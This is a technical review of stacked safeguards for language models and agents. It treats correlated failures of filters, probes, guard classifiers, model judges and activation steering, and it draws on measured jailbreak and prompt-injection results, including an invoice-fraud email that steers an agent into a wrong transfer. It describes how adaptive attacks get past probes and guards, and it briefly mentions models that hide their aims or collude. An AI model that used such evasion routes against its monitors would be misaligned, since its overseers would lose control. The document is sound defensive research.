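Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail together only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated, which makes nine of the layers useless.

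Most real stacks fall somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the layers' failure rates. The second is the extra risk from the layers' tendency to fail together, which φ (phi) measures. φ is at most 1, and it is 0 if the failures are independent.

If both layers miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. Independent layers then have a joint miss rate of 1%. At φ = 0.43, the median that Yang found between pairs of model judges, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. The second layer therefore stops about half of the attacks that the first misses, when the company might have expected it to stop nine out of ten.

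A low φ can also mislead, because φ can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For layers that miss 3% and 72% of attacks, φ can be at most about 0.11. At that value, every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one, so the worse layer adds nothing. A designer who saw φ = 0.11 might still think the layers were almost independent.

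### Why separately built layers fail together

Engineers met this problem decades ago in systems such as reactor shutdown software, where separate teams write different versions of the same program in the hope that they won't fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a result that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Even if two versions fail independently on any given input, they fail together more often than multiplication predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a version fails on a particular input, then

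P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The same reasoning applies to safety layers. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard to detect, and each layer misses half of those and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Both layers miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, and φ is 0.44. Even if the layers work in completely different ways, an attack that one misses is probably a hard one, which the other may miss too.

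Littlewood and colleagues assume that inputs follow a fixed pattern, but an attacker can choose them. In this example, an attacker who learned which attacks were hard to stop could send only those, and 25% would get past both layers.

Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have, but systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so we can infer little about any particular combination from the average.

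### Three questions about overlap

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), published in August and revised in November, distinguishes three questions that people may have in mind when they ask whether two layers fail together.

| Question | How to answer it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same harmful requests get past each layer? | Attack each layer alone and compare the requests that succeed | The fraudster can get a new account number past a probe with one email and past a model judge with another |
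| Do two layers miss the same prompt? | Give both layers identical prompts | A single email gets past both |
| What gets past the whole stack? | Attack the assembled stack | The fraudster writes the email with the complete system in mind |

Using the identity to predict how a deployed stack will perform on a given set of prompts requires miss rates and φ measured by testing every layer on the same prompts, since all the layers face the same email. Researchers often have only the results of attacks on separate layers. Neither kind of test shows what an attacker could achieve by targeting the whole stack.

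### Seven safeguards tested alone

Alotaibi and colleagues tested seven safeguards on two open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Two are simple filters on the prompt's wording. One blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other uses a statistic to flag unusual tokens. Two more are probes that read an early layer and a middle layer of the model. The fifth is an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier that checks both prompts and responses.

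The other two safeguards change what the model generates. The refusal prompt is an added instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. The voting safeguard makes several slightly altered copies of the user's prompt, has the model respond to each, and sorts the responses into refusals and answers. It then returns a response from the larger group.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests and set the detectors' thresholds to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions. Their main attack adapted its prompts to each safeguard. They ran it three times and had another language model grade whether the responses were harmful. A second attack tested only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The last column of the table comes from 100 harmless prompts on similar topics and includes the model's own refusals.

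| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of main attack | Success of second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting safeguard | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

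Against the main attack, only the guard made a large difference. The voting safeguard helped a little, and the other five had no clear effect.

The guard did much worse against the second attack, which got through 19% of the time despite testing far fewer prompts. This attack was less successful than the main one against every other safeguard. The guard classified most of the main attack's prompts as dangerous but many of the second attack's as harmless. A company that had tested only the main attack would have greatly overestimated the guard, its best layer.

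The improbable-text filter's performance depended even more on the attack. It blocked every prompt from an older type of attack but none from the main one. Multiplying miss rates measured against different attacks can therefore give a figure that applies to no real attacker.

A probe with a good AUROC on ordinary prompts can still fail against prompts optimised to evade it. The middle-layer probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the main attack had optimised against it. The highest score among them was −10.5, well below the alarm threshold of −5.2. Anthropic found that probes can complement text classifiers on recorded attacks, but that advantage may disappear when an attacker adapts to the probe.

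The early-layer probe had a more basic fault. It separated two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64), so it had mostly learned to recognise the type of text.

### Agreement with no defence at all

The researchers calculated φ for each pair of safeguards from the separate attacks to find out whether the same requests got past both. To see how much the attack's results would match between runs, they first ran it three times on Vicuna without any safeguard, changing only the random choices, and compared the requests on which it succeeded. The three comparisons gave φ values of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66, averaging 0.62. Because these runs had no safeguards, their agreement can't come from a weakness that two safeguards share.

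The six safeguards other than the guard form 15 pairs, with φ between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair clearly exceeds 0.62, the level that the attack reaches by itself. Ten pairs are below that level and the highest is only 0.026 above it, while the no-defence comparisons differ from one another by as much as 0.094. These figures are therefore not clear evidence that the safeguards have serious weaknesses in common. The φ for the two probes does not stand out, even though they read the same model and learned from the same examples.

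This result means that the experiment can't attribute the safeguards' overlapping failures to a similarity between particular safeguards. It does not show that the safeguards fail independently, which would put φ near 0. The second attack led to the same conclusion, since only one pair exceeded the no-defence average of 0.30, and only slightly. The conclusion also held when a human annotator's labels replaced the automatic grades on the responses the annotator had reviewed.

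The August version of the paper reached a stronger conclusion. It reported φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for the 15 pairs and attributed the overlap to the model that all the safeguards protect. In the revision, Alotaibi and colleagues disclose that an earlier version let attacks on different safeguards share the same random choices, so the attacks on two safeguards that did nothing would be identical. After correcting this, they no longer claim that the shared model causes the overlap. Testing that claim would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same.

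### Requests that are easier to elicit

Much of the agreement seems to arise because the requests vary in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result. Vicuna complies readily with some harmful requests and rarely with others, so separate attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

The researchers estimated the size of this effect in two ways. They first adjusted for how easy each request was, measured by the attack's success rate on the unprotected model. This reduced the average φ for the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They then fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards had in common. It predicted an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

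These percentages depend heavily on the setting. With the first method, difficulty explained 48% of the agreement under the second attack, and 34% under the main attack on Llama 2.

The guard's φ with the other safeguards was only 0.01 to 0.11, but this is weak evidence that it is an exception, because the guard let through just 3% of attacks and at that rate φ can't go much above 0.1. Its φ of 0.11 with the improbable-text filter is about the maximum, so nearly every request that got past the guard also got past that filter. Its φ with the unusual-token filter was 0.01, but that filter stopped almost nothing. Only nine of the 300 attacks on the guard succeeded, so chance could easily produce the differences between these values.

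### The same prompts for every safeguard

The researchers next collected the 800 final prompts from one run of the main attack on each safeguard and on unprotected Vicuna. They gave every prompt to every safeguard and to the unprotected model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked (of 800) | φ with the unprotected model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
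| Unusual-token filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Voting safeguard | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

Neither the improbable-text filter nor the early-layer probe blocked a single prompt, so the user received Vicuna's own response every time, and the two layers have a φ of 1.000 with each other. Two more safeguards were almost as inactive. A correlation between such layers mainly reflects where the developers set the thresholds, rather than whether the layers share blind spots. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

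The middle-layer probe also failed on prompts that were not tailored to evade it. It let through 96% of these 800 prompts, most of which targeted something else.

On Llama 2, the same type of probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.965 because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts, though many of them would have succeeded. Operators who count blocked attacks can easily credit a filter with stopping attacks that the model would have resisted on its own.

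### Attacking the assembled stack

A company that has tested its layers separately might predict the stack's performance by counting the requests that got past every layer. The researchers compared this prediction with the result of attacking the assembled stack.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
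| Six safeguards, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both wording filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-token filter and voting safeguard | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The full seven-layer stack blocked too many attacks for a useful comparison, and the researchers could not distinguish its performance from the guard's alone. Without the guard, attacks succeeded 57% of the time, ten percentage points more than predicted. The six remaining safeguards together improved on the best single one by about 7 points, instead of the predicted 17. None of the four pairs of safeguards did better than the stronger safeguard in it did alone.

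Llama 2 gave similar results, with lower attack success rates. Attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the six safeguards, compared with a predicted 1.3%, and 5.3% against the best single safeguard. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded.

Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards. Chance in the attack may explain much of it, though. The prediction counts a request only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and an attack can fail through bad luck. Consider two safeguards that do nothing. Each attack succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs agree at φ = 0.62, so the identity predicts

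0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

A stack of two useless safeguards would still let through 74%, close to the 75% measured for the two probes. The predicted figure for the probes was 67%. Whatever the cause of this gap, the prediction makes the stack look safer than it is.

Multiplying the success rates would be even more misleading. For the six safeguards without the guard, the product is about 14%, mainly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times.

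### False refusals and interacting layers

When layers make the same mistakes, they protect less but also refuse fewer harmless prompts in total, because a stack refuses a prompt if any one of its layers does. Two layers that each refuse 10% of harmless prompts will together refuse 19% if they act independently, but only about 15% at φ = 0.43.

The seven safeguards did overlap in this way when the researchers tested them separately: 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if the safeguards had acted independently. The assembled stack, however, refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. On another 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models often refuse them by mistake, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the stack refused 99.5% (398 prompts).

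The refusal prompt and the voting safeguard can interact because both change the generation itself. A filter only decides whether text may pass, so adding one doesn't alter what the others receive. Vicuna might answer a harmless question despite the refusal prompt, and it might also answer most of the altered copies without that prompt. But if it receives altered copies and an instruction that encourages refusal, it may refuse most of them, and the vote then returns a refusal to the user. The prompt and the voting safeguard also affect the probes, which read activations from the generation.

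The extra layers were not worth adding against the main attack. The guard alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts, while the full stack let through 2% and refused 83%. A company would probably see fewer refusals in its ordinary traffic, because the harmless test prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones.

### Choosing a better combination

Other combinations may work much better. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, including guards on the input and output and changes to the user's prompt. They found that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of usefulness.

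How the two studies chose their defences probably explains part of the difference. Luo and Han measured how each combination affected the model's usefulness and dropped those that did too much damage. Alotaibi and colleagues chose safeguards that work in different ways and kept all seven, even after some proved useless. The attacks also differed. Luo and Han used five representative attacks, selected by their success on unprotected models. Such attacks are an easier test than one that adapts to the combined defences.

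Both studies used single prompts in which the user was the attacker, so they do not cover the invoice fraud, in which an agent reads a fraudster's email and calls tools. Vicuna and Llama 2 are also small models from 2023, far weaker than those in current agents.

Repeating the seven-layer test on stronger systems would be difficult, because φ is hard to estimate when attacks rarely succeed. On the unprotected Llama 2, the main attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and φ in the three no-defence comparisons ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which was too wide a range to judge any pair of safeguards. Attacks on the best current agents often succeed only a few percent of the time, so researchers would need to run many more attacks to measure the overlap between layers.

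The seven safeguards did not include a steering vector. Like the refusal prompt, steering changes what the model generates, so it could interact with other layers in similar ways. If a probe with weights w reads an activation after steering has added αv, the probe's raw score changes by α(w·v), even on harmless prompts. A company that uses both should therefore set the probe's threshold with steering on.

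## Stacking rules, model judges and steering around an agent

Security advice for agents tends to assume that layers fail independently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, recommends "multiple independent controls at different layers", such as a safety-trained model, filters on tool output and sandboxes. The seven-layer study casts doubt on that assumption for chat models, but it included no fixed rules or tool calls. Yang (October 2026) studied layers that check agents' actions and found that rules and model judges mostly missed different actions, while pairs of judges often missed the same ones.

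### Testing every layer on the same actions

Yang tested the 174 pattern-matching rules and four model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, on the same 1,119 proposed actions, including commands that destroy data or expose passwords. A layer should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and only warn about the other 180.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
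|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The Opus judge missed 59 harmful actions. The rules missed only 7 of those, but the Haiku judge missed 29.

The difference probably comes from how the layers work. A rule reacts to a listed pattern even if the action seems harmless, and a judge can recognise a danger that nobody listed. Two judges, however, rely on language models reading the same text. Using models from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses did with one another.

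The judges' misses overlap partly because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of their extra joint misses, depending on the method, so the data don't establish what causes the rest.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If k independent layers each missed a share g of attacks, they would jointly miss g^k, and the formula would give n = k.

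For the rules and the Opus judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, so

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1

For the Haiku and Opus judges, g is 0.105, so

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

The rules and one judge therefore protect as well as two independent layers, while the two judges together protect about as well as one and a third independent layers.

The value of n can be well above 1 even if one layer adds nothing. Suppose one layer misses 5% of attacks, another misses 50%, and every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one. The joint miss rate is then 5% and g is about 0.158, which gives n ≈ 1.6. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible n beside each result. For the rules and the Opus judge, that minimum is 1.06, so their score of 2.1 reflects separate protection.

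### What another layer adds

A judge in this study could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or escalate it to a person. Yang scored escalations once as catches and once as misses, because which is right depends on whether someone is there to review them.

Yang measured what an extra layer contributes by taking each possible group of three judges and counting the harmful actions that the group missed but the extra layer caught. The table sums these counts over all four groups, so one action can be counted up to four times. Escalations count as misses in the miss rates.

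| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches if escalation counts as a catch | Extra catches if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 31 | 86 |
| Rules plus a pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 31 | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 21 | 22 |
| A simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 9 |

The rules added more than a fourth judge under either method, but the size of their lead depends mostly on GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Counting those escalations as catches lowers its miss rate from 9.8%, which is similar to the other judges' rates, to 1.4%. Any group that included it then had only five misses left for another layer to catch. The fourth judge's 21 extra catches all came from adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude models, and eight of them were escalations.

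Counting every escalation as a catch assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so the stricter method is probably more accurate for many companies. By that method, the rules combined with any one judge missed 7 to 14 harmful actions, while all four judges together missed 19. A company with one judge would therefore have caught more harmful actions by adding these rules than by adding the other three judges.

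A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. The cloud pack reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth but added no protection, because the judges already stopped every harmful action it newly caught. The blocklist missed almost everything but still caught a few actions that three judges had missed. Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack.

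### Where the result may not hold

The study did not test attackers who adapt to the layers. Someone who knew the rules could look for a harmful action that none of them covers, and then the judge would be the only protection. The near-independence was found on these 560 actions and may not hold against such an attacker.

Rules work poorly in areas they were not written for, even without an attacker. Their miss rate there is 52.9%, so they let through about half of what a judge misses, even if the two make their mistakes independently.

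Yang also ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky commands collected by another research team. Every layer missed most of them. On this set, the misses of the rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap, though each judge's misses still overlapped less with the rules' than with the other judges'. Even on the main collection, Yang could not statistically confirm independence, mainly because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate association.

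The judges saw only the proposed action. In the invoice case, they would see a transfer of £4,200 to an account number, but not that the number came from an email. The email could fool a judge that reads the whole record, but it couldn't affect a check against a list of approved accounts. The judge and the list should therefore rarely fail on the same cases, though Yang tested text patterns, not rules of this kind.

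### Steering and an alarm with the same trigger

Steering differs from both rules and judges in how it works, so by Yang's reasoning it is a promising addition. But conditional steering needs a detector, and a company might be tempted to use one probe both to switch on the steering and to call in a judge. If the probe misses an attack, neither responds. The share of attacks that get through is then

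m + (1 − m) × s × j

The share of attacks that get through is m + (1 − m) × s × j, where m is the probe's miss rate, s is the share of detected attacks that steering fails to stop, and j is the share of those remaining attacks that the judge misses. If m is 20%, s is 30% and j is 10%, the result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 22.4%. Even perfect steering and a perfect judge would leave it at 20%.

Suppose the judge instead reviews every payment, whatever the probe's score. Steering alone lets through 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. If the judge misses 10% of those, only 4.4% get through. The judge has to read more, but the same components let through only about a fifth as much as before.

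Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *ARGUS*, a system for models that process images, video and audio, in which steering and a follow-up check share a trigger. An early probe looks for an injected instruction. If it finds one, the software steers the model towards the user's request, and a later probe checks whether the model is still following the attacker. If it is, the software replaces the answer with a refusal.

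On images, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time without a defence, 4.3% with steering triggered by the early probe, and 0.1% with the final check as well. The final check clearly helped when steering failed. The tests provide little evidence about failures of the probe, however, because it detected almost all the attacks, which followed a single format and did not adapt to the defence. The tests also had the models answer questions rather than call tools, and all three stages relied on the same model's activations.

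Always-on steering avoids the trigger altogether. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, steers a model only while it reads tool results, where injected instructions arrive. He finds a direction by comparing cases in which the model followed an injected instruction with cases in which it resisted. The software then changes the activation of every token in a tool result to

h' = h − αv, rescaled to the original length of h

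Steering is not applied directly to the user's request or the model's own output. On 180 AgentDojo cases, this method reduced attack success from 47.5% to 7.9% on the open model gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% on Qwen3-30B. Both models still completed about 94% of the ordinary tasks they had completed without steering. An attacker that kept revising its text against the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without steering.

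The method is weaker against attacks like the invoice fraud, where the agent uses the right tool with a wrong argument. In a small adaptive test of such attacks, 13 of 18 still succeeded. Russinovich found a likely reason by probing the model's activations. Probes on the injected text, or on the end of the prompt, predicted these failures no better than guessing (AUROC 0.45 to 0.53). Probes applied as the model wrote the wrong value did much better (0.82 to 0.90), but by then the model had apparently made its decision, and steering at that stage made no detectable difference.

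A probe on the fraudster's email might therefore miss the attack, and any steering or judge triggered by the probe would then stay inactive. Russinovich suggests adding a control that tracks where each argument came from. One such system accepts a value only if it comes from the user or from a source the user named. It would reject the new account number because the user mentioned the invoice but not the email.

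### Effects on the other layers

Unlike a filter, steering acts on the agent's computation, so it can change what every later layer receives. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an experiment in which steering switched a model from one tool to another, and the model then wrote arguments to suit the new tool. If steering turned the £4,200 transfer into an email to the supplier, a rule for transfers would have nothing to check. That is fine if the email only asks for confirmation, but if it includes confidential details, the company needs a rule for emails too.

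Steering may also affect the written reasoning that a judge relies on. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether steering could make a small Qwen model's reasoning less open about what had influenced its answer. It did in coding tasks, but not in another type of task. Safety steering has a different aim and may not have this effect, but a company should check its judge's miss rate with steering on.

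Errors in the agent's summary of a document can also mislead a judge that relies on it. Russinovich found that gpt-oss-20b's summaries of steered web pages sometimes lost facts. When he placed ordinary test questions inside steered text, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and its success at following detailed instructions fell by 15.2. Giving the judge the original email instead of the agent's summary would avoid passing on such errors.

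A simpler remedy for probes is to place them at layers before the steering. Steering can't affect activations at earlier layers, so a probe there gives the same score for a piece of text whether or not the software steers later ones. Lu and colleagues detect in the early layers and steer in the middle ones, but their final probe reads late layers, so it has to work on activations that steering has altered.

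The layer most at risk from steering may be the model's own safety training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three small, older open models towards harmless goals, such as writing answers in a set data format, and the models refused fewer harmful requests. *Deep Noir* (2026) found that the more strongly researchers steered a model to improve its performance on an ordinary task, the more vulnerable it became to injected instructions.

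A company could easily overlook these side effects in a stack. If it steered its agent to produce tidy payment records, the agent might also propose more harmful actions. More attacks could then succeed even if the outside monitor's miss rate stayed the same. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes the steering direction, layer or strength. In a preliminary test, they reduced the damage by including harmful prompts among the examples used to build the direction.

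### A small test of steering with an input filter

The only direct measurement of conditional steering combined with a separate filter comes from *Defense Complementarity*, part of the documentation for Vauban, a software package of defences for language models. It reports 34 attack configurations against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

| Defence | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Conditional steering (CAST) | 24 of 34 (70.6%) |
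| Filter that rewrites or blocks suspicious prompts | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| Both | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |

The filter caught six of the ten attacks that steering missed, so four got past both layers. If the layers had failed independently, about 7.6 attacks would be expected to get past both, so each layer tended to stop what the other missed.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The developers' choice of attacks could have produced the pattern, since any two layers will look complementary if each attack targets only one of them. Four attacks defeated both layers, so the documentation's explanation that the layers fail on different kinds of attack can't be complete. The filter can also use a direction in the model's activations to find suspicious text, so it may not be fully separate from the steering. The developers tested the attacks on a model without tools, and the documentation gives no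 figures for harmless prompts.

The package includes a third layer that checks the output. If it finds something harmful, it discards the text and can have the model try again with stronger steering. According to the documentation, all three layers together blocked about 100% of the attacks, but the first two had left only four for the third to stop.

### Conditions that defeat several techniques

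Tests on known attacks can't show whether layers would fail together under conditions that have not yet occurred. Dung and Mai address this question by argument, considering which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI safety techniques fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, AI systems that collude, and training that generalises dangerously to new situations.

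Three of the techniques are training methods that fit easily into current practice: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that five or six of the conditions could make each of them fail, and these conditions are almost the same for all three. They list only two for representation engineering, the family that includes steering: early deception by the model and dangerous generalisation. They therefore consider it a useful addition to the training methods.

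However, those three methods share both of its weak points. If a model learned early in training to hide its aims, its safety training and the steering might fail together. Dung and Mai don't include outside monitoring in their comparison, though they call it promising because it works so differently.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They found no evidence that representation engineering seriously reduces performance, but several later tests of steering found large losses, so their judgement now looks too favourable. If steering makes an agent noticeably less useful, companies may turn it off, which is another of the seven conditions. A yes-or-no table also can't show how often two techniques would fail together, so researchers can use it to choose which combinations to test, but they still need to run the tests.

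### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured what steering and an outside monitor each contribute when both protect a tool-using agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) divides existing defences against injection into those that change the agent and those that watch it, but tests only outside monitors. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) steers agents either all the time or only when a score is high, but compares them only with unsteered agents. Luo and colleagues kept an outside judge in every version of Agent MechSuits, so the judge's effect cannot be separated from that of steering.

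Russinovich comes closest because he tested steering and outside filters separately on the same agent tasks. The table shows his comparison on gpt-oss-20b. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are guard classifiers that remove suspicious text from tool results.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence | User's task completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 55% |
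| Steering | 9.1% | 90.6% | 72% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 31% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 11% |

He did not combine them, but his figures give a rough idea of what to expect. If PromptGuard-2 stopped the same proportion of attacks with steering on as it does alone, the success rate with both would be

0.091 × 0.205 / 0.483 ≈ 3.9%

Dividing by 0.483 avoids counting the model's own resistance twice.

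This estimate is too optimistic because some tasks are harder to protect than others. Of the 85 attacks that succeeded without a defence, 26 involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on instructions in the retrieved material. With steering, 16 of those 26 attacks still succeeded, as did none of the other 59. With PromptGuard-2, 15 of the 26 and 21 of the 59 still succeeded. Applying the same formula to each group separately gives about 9 successful attacks (16 × 15 / 26) in the harder group and none in the other, or 5.2% of all 176 cases. If the two defences fail on the same tasks within the harder group, the rate could be as high as 8.5%.

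Measuring the combination against these fixed attacks would not show how well it works against the attacker that revised its text. PromptGuard-2 gave almost no protection against that attacker, so the combination might do little better than steering alone.

A proper experiment would test four versions of the same agent, with no added defence, steering alone, an outside monitor alone, and both. The attacker should know which layers are on and have the same number of attempts to adapt to each version. The researchers should then run every final attack against all four versions, so that they can measure how often the two defences catch or miss the same attacks separately from how well the attacker adapts. They should also record completed tasks, delays and false alarms, including alarms raised when a supplier really has changed banks.

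Three further comparisons would help to explain the result:

- Conditional steering and the monitor could share a trigger in one version and have separate triggers in another, to measure what a shared probe costs.
- A random direction of the same strength could replace the steering direction. In one of Russinovich's tests, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time with a random direction and 2.6% with the fitted one, but random directions also disrupted ordinary tasks.
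- A set of rules or a second judge could replace steering, because a company needs to know whether steering adds more than a layer that is easier to install.

The experiment would need about 1,500 separate attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 5% one. Running the same attacks against every version would reduce that number, and starting with a model that attackers can still fool fairly often would make the overlap easier to measure.
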